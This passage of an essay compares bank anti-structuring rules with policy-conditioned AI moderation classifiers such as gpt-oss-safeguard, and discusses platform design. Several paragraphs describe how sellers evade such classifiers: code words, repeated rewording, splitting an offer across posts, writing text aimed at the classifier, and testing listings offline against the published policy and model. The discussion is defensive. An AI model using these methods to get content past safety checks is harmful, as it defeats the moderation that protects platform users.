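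The law thus adds a rule about purpose to an exact threshold. Such a rule can hurt people who earned their money legally. In 2014, after press reports about small businesses that had lost their savings, the US tax authority said it would generally stop seizing legally earned cash solely because the owner had split up deposits.

Social media users reword posts for similar reasons, for example by writing "unalive" where they think a filter will catch "kill". A language model handles this better than a list of banned words, because it may have learned the substitute from other people's posts or can guess its meaning from the sentence. But a user has several advantages over a depositor.

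Rewording a listing to get it past a classifier is rarely a crime, and trying again takes almost no effort. If each version has a 10% chance of getting past, and the chances are independent, a seller who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^20). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that detects one rewording will probably detect similar ones. The marketplace can still make trial and error harder by limiting how often a seller may resubmit a rejected listing.

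Ratzlaf's cheques were worth the same however he divided the cash, but a listing that is too obscure for the classifier may also be too obscure for buyers. Sellers can get around this by dividing the offer, with a photograph of the box in one post, "$15" in another and the delivery terms in a private message, so that no single post breaks the rule. Platforms therefore need a check that sometimes judges a seller's recent posts together, similar to the bank's aggregation rule, and they need it more than banks do.

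Some users also write text meant to influence the classifier. Neumann and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on a prompt alone. The cash check has no close equivalent, because its program adds up amounts and doesn't respond to written instructions. A platform has to test its whole system for this weakness, since better policy wording may not remove it.

### Whether to publish the exact rule

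Banks don't publish the thresholds or patterns their monitoring checks use, and US law forbids them to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. People can obey the law without knowing those thresholds, whereas users need to see a content policy's rules to follow them or to argue that a moderator misapplied them. Facebook kept its detailed moderation guidelines internal for years, then published them in April 2018.

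Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may not want to disclose the instructions they give a model because this could make evasion easier. The risk is greater with a policy-conditioned classifier than with older software. If a marketplace publishes the exact text it sends to gpt-oss-safeguard, a seller can download the same model, paste in the policy and test listings at home until one passes. A money launderer can't test transactions this way because they have no copy of the bank's monitoring system.

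A sensible compromise would be to publish every clause that can cause a user to lose a post or an account, and keep private the score threshold, the test cases and any list of current code words. The code words help the model recognise an offer of medicine, but they don't change what the policy forbids. Any instruction that does change what is forbidden belongs in the public policy. Platforms can therefore follow banks in keeping detection details private, but keeping the rules themselves private would defeat the purpose of having a written policy.

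### Amounts, words and communities

Chaudhri and colleagues think executable rules work best when the requirements are precise and the facts are measurable. A cash deposit mostly fits, because it has an amount, a date and an account number, and $11,000 means the same thing at every branch. Names and business relationships are messier, as sanctions screening shows, but the bank can usually ask the customer for a document.

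The same post can mean different things in different places. "Twenty beans, $15" is an ordinary offer on a gardening page and possibly an illegal one in a group whose members call pills beans. A classifier that receives only those words can't tell which it is, however good its policy is. The marketplace has to decide whether to also send it the group's name, the earlier messages and the seller's other listings. That decision resembles the bank's task of mapping terms to data fields, but is harder because nobody can list in advance all the context that might matter. Sending more context also means processing more of people's conversations.

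An exact rule doesn't solve the problem if the input is an image. In December 2025, a photographer from Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's policy required, and few content rules are easier to check. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026.

Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English among the reasons platforms don't yet rely more widely on these models alone. They expect such problems to become negligible as models improve, but a platform should test each language before assuming this. A bank can use the same test deposits in Lisbon and Helsinki, apart from the currency and the local threshold, but a platform needs test posts written by Portuguese and Finnish speakers. Translations of its English examples would leave out the slang and local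 insults that its moderators have to judge in those languages.
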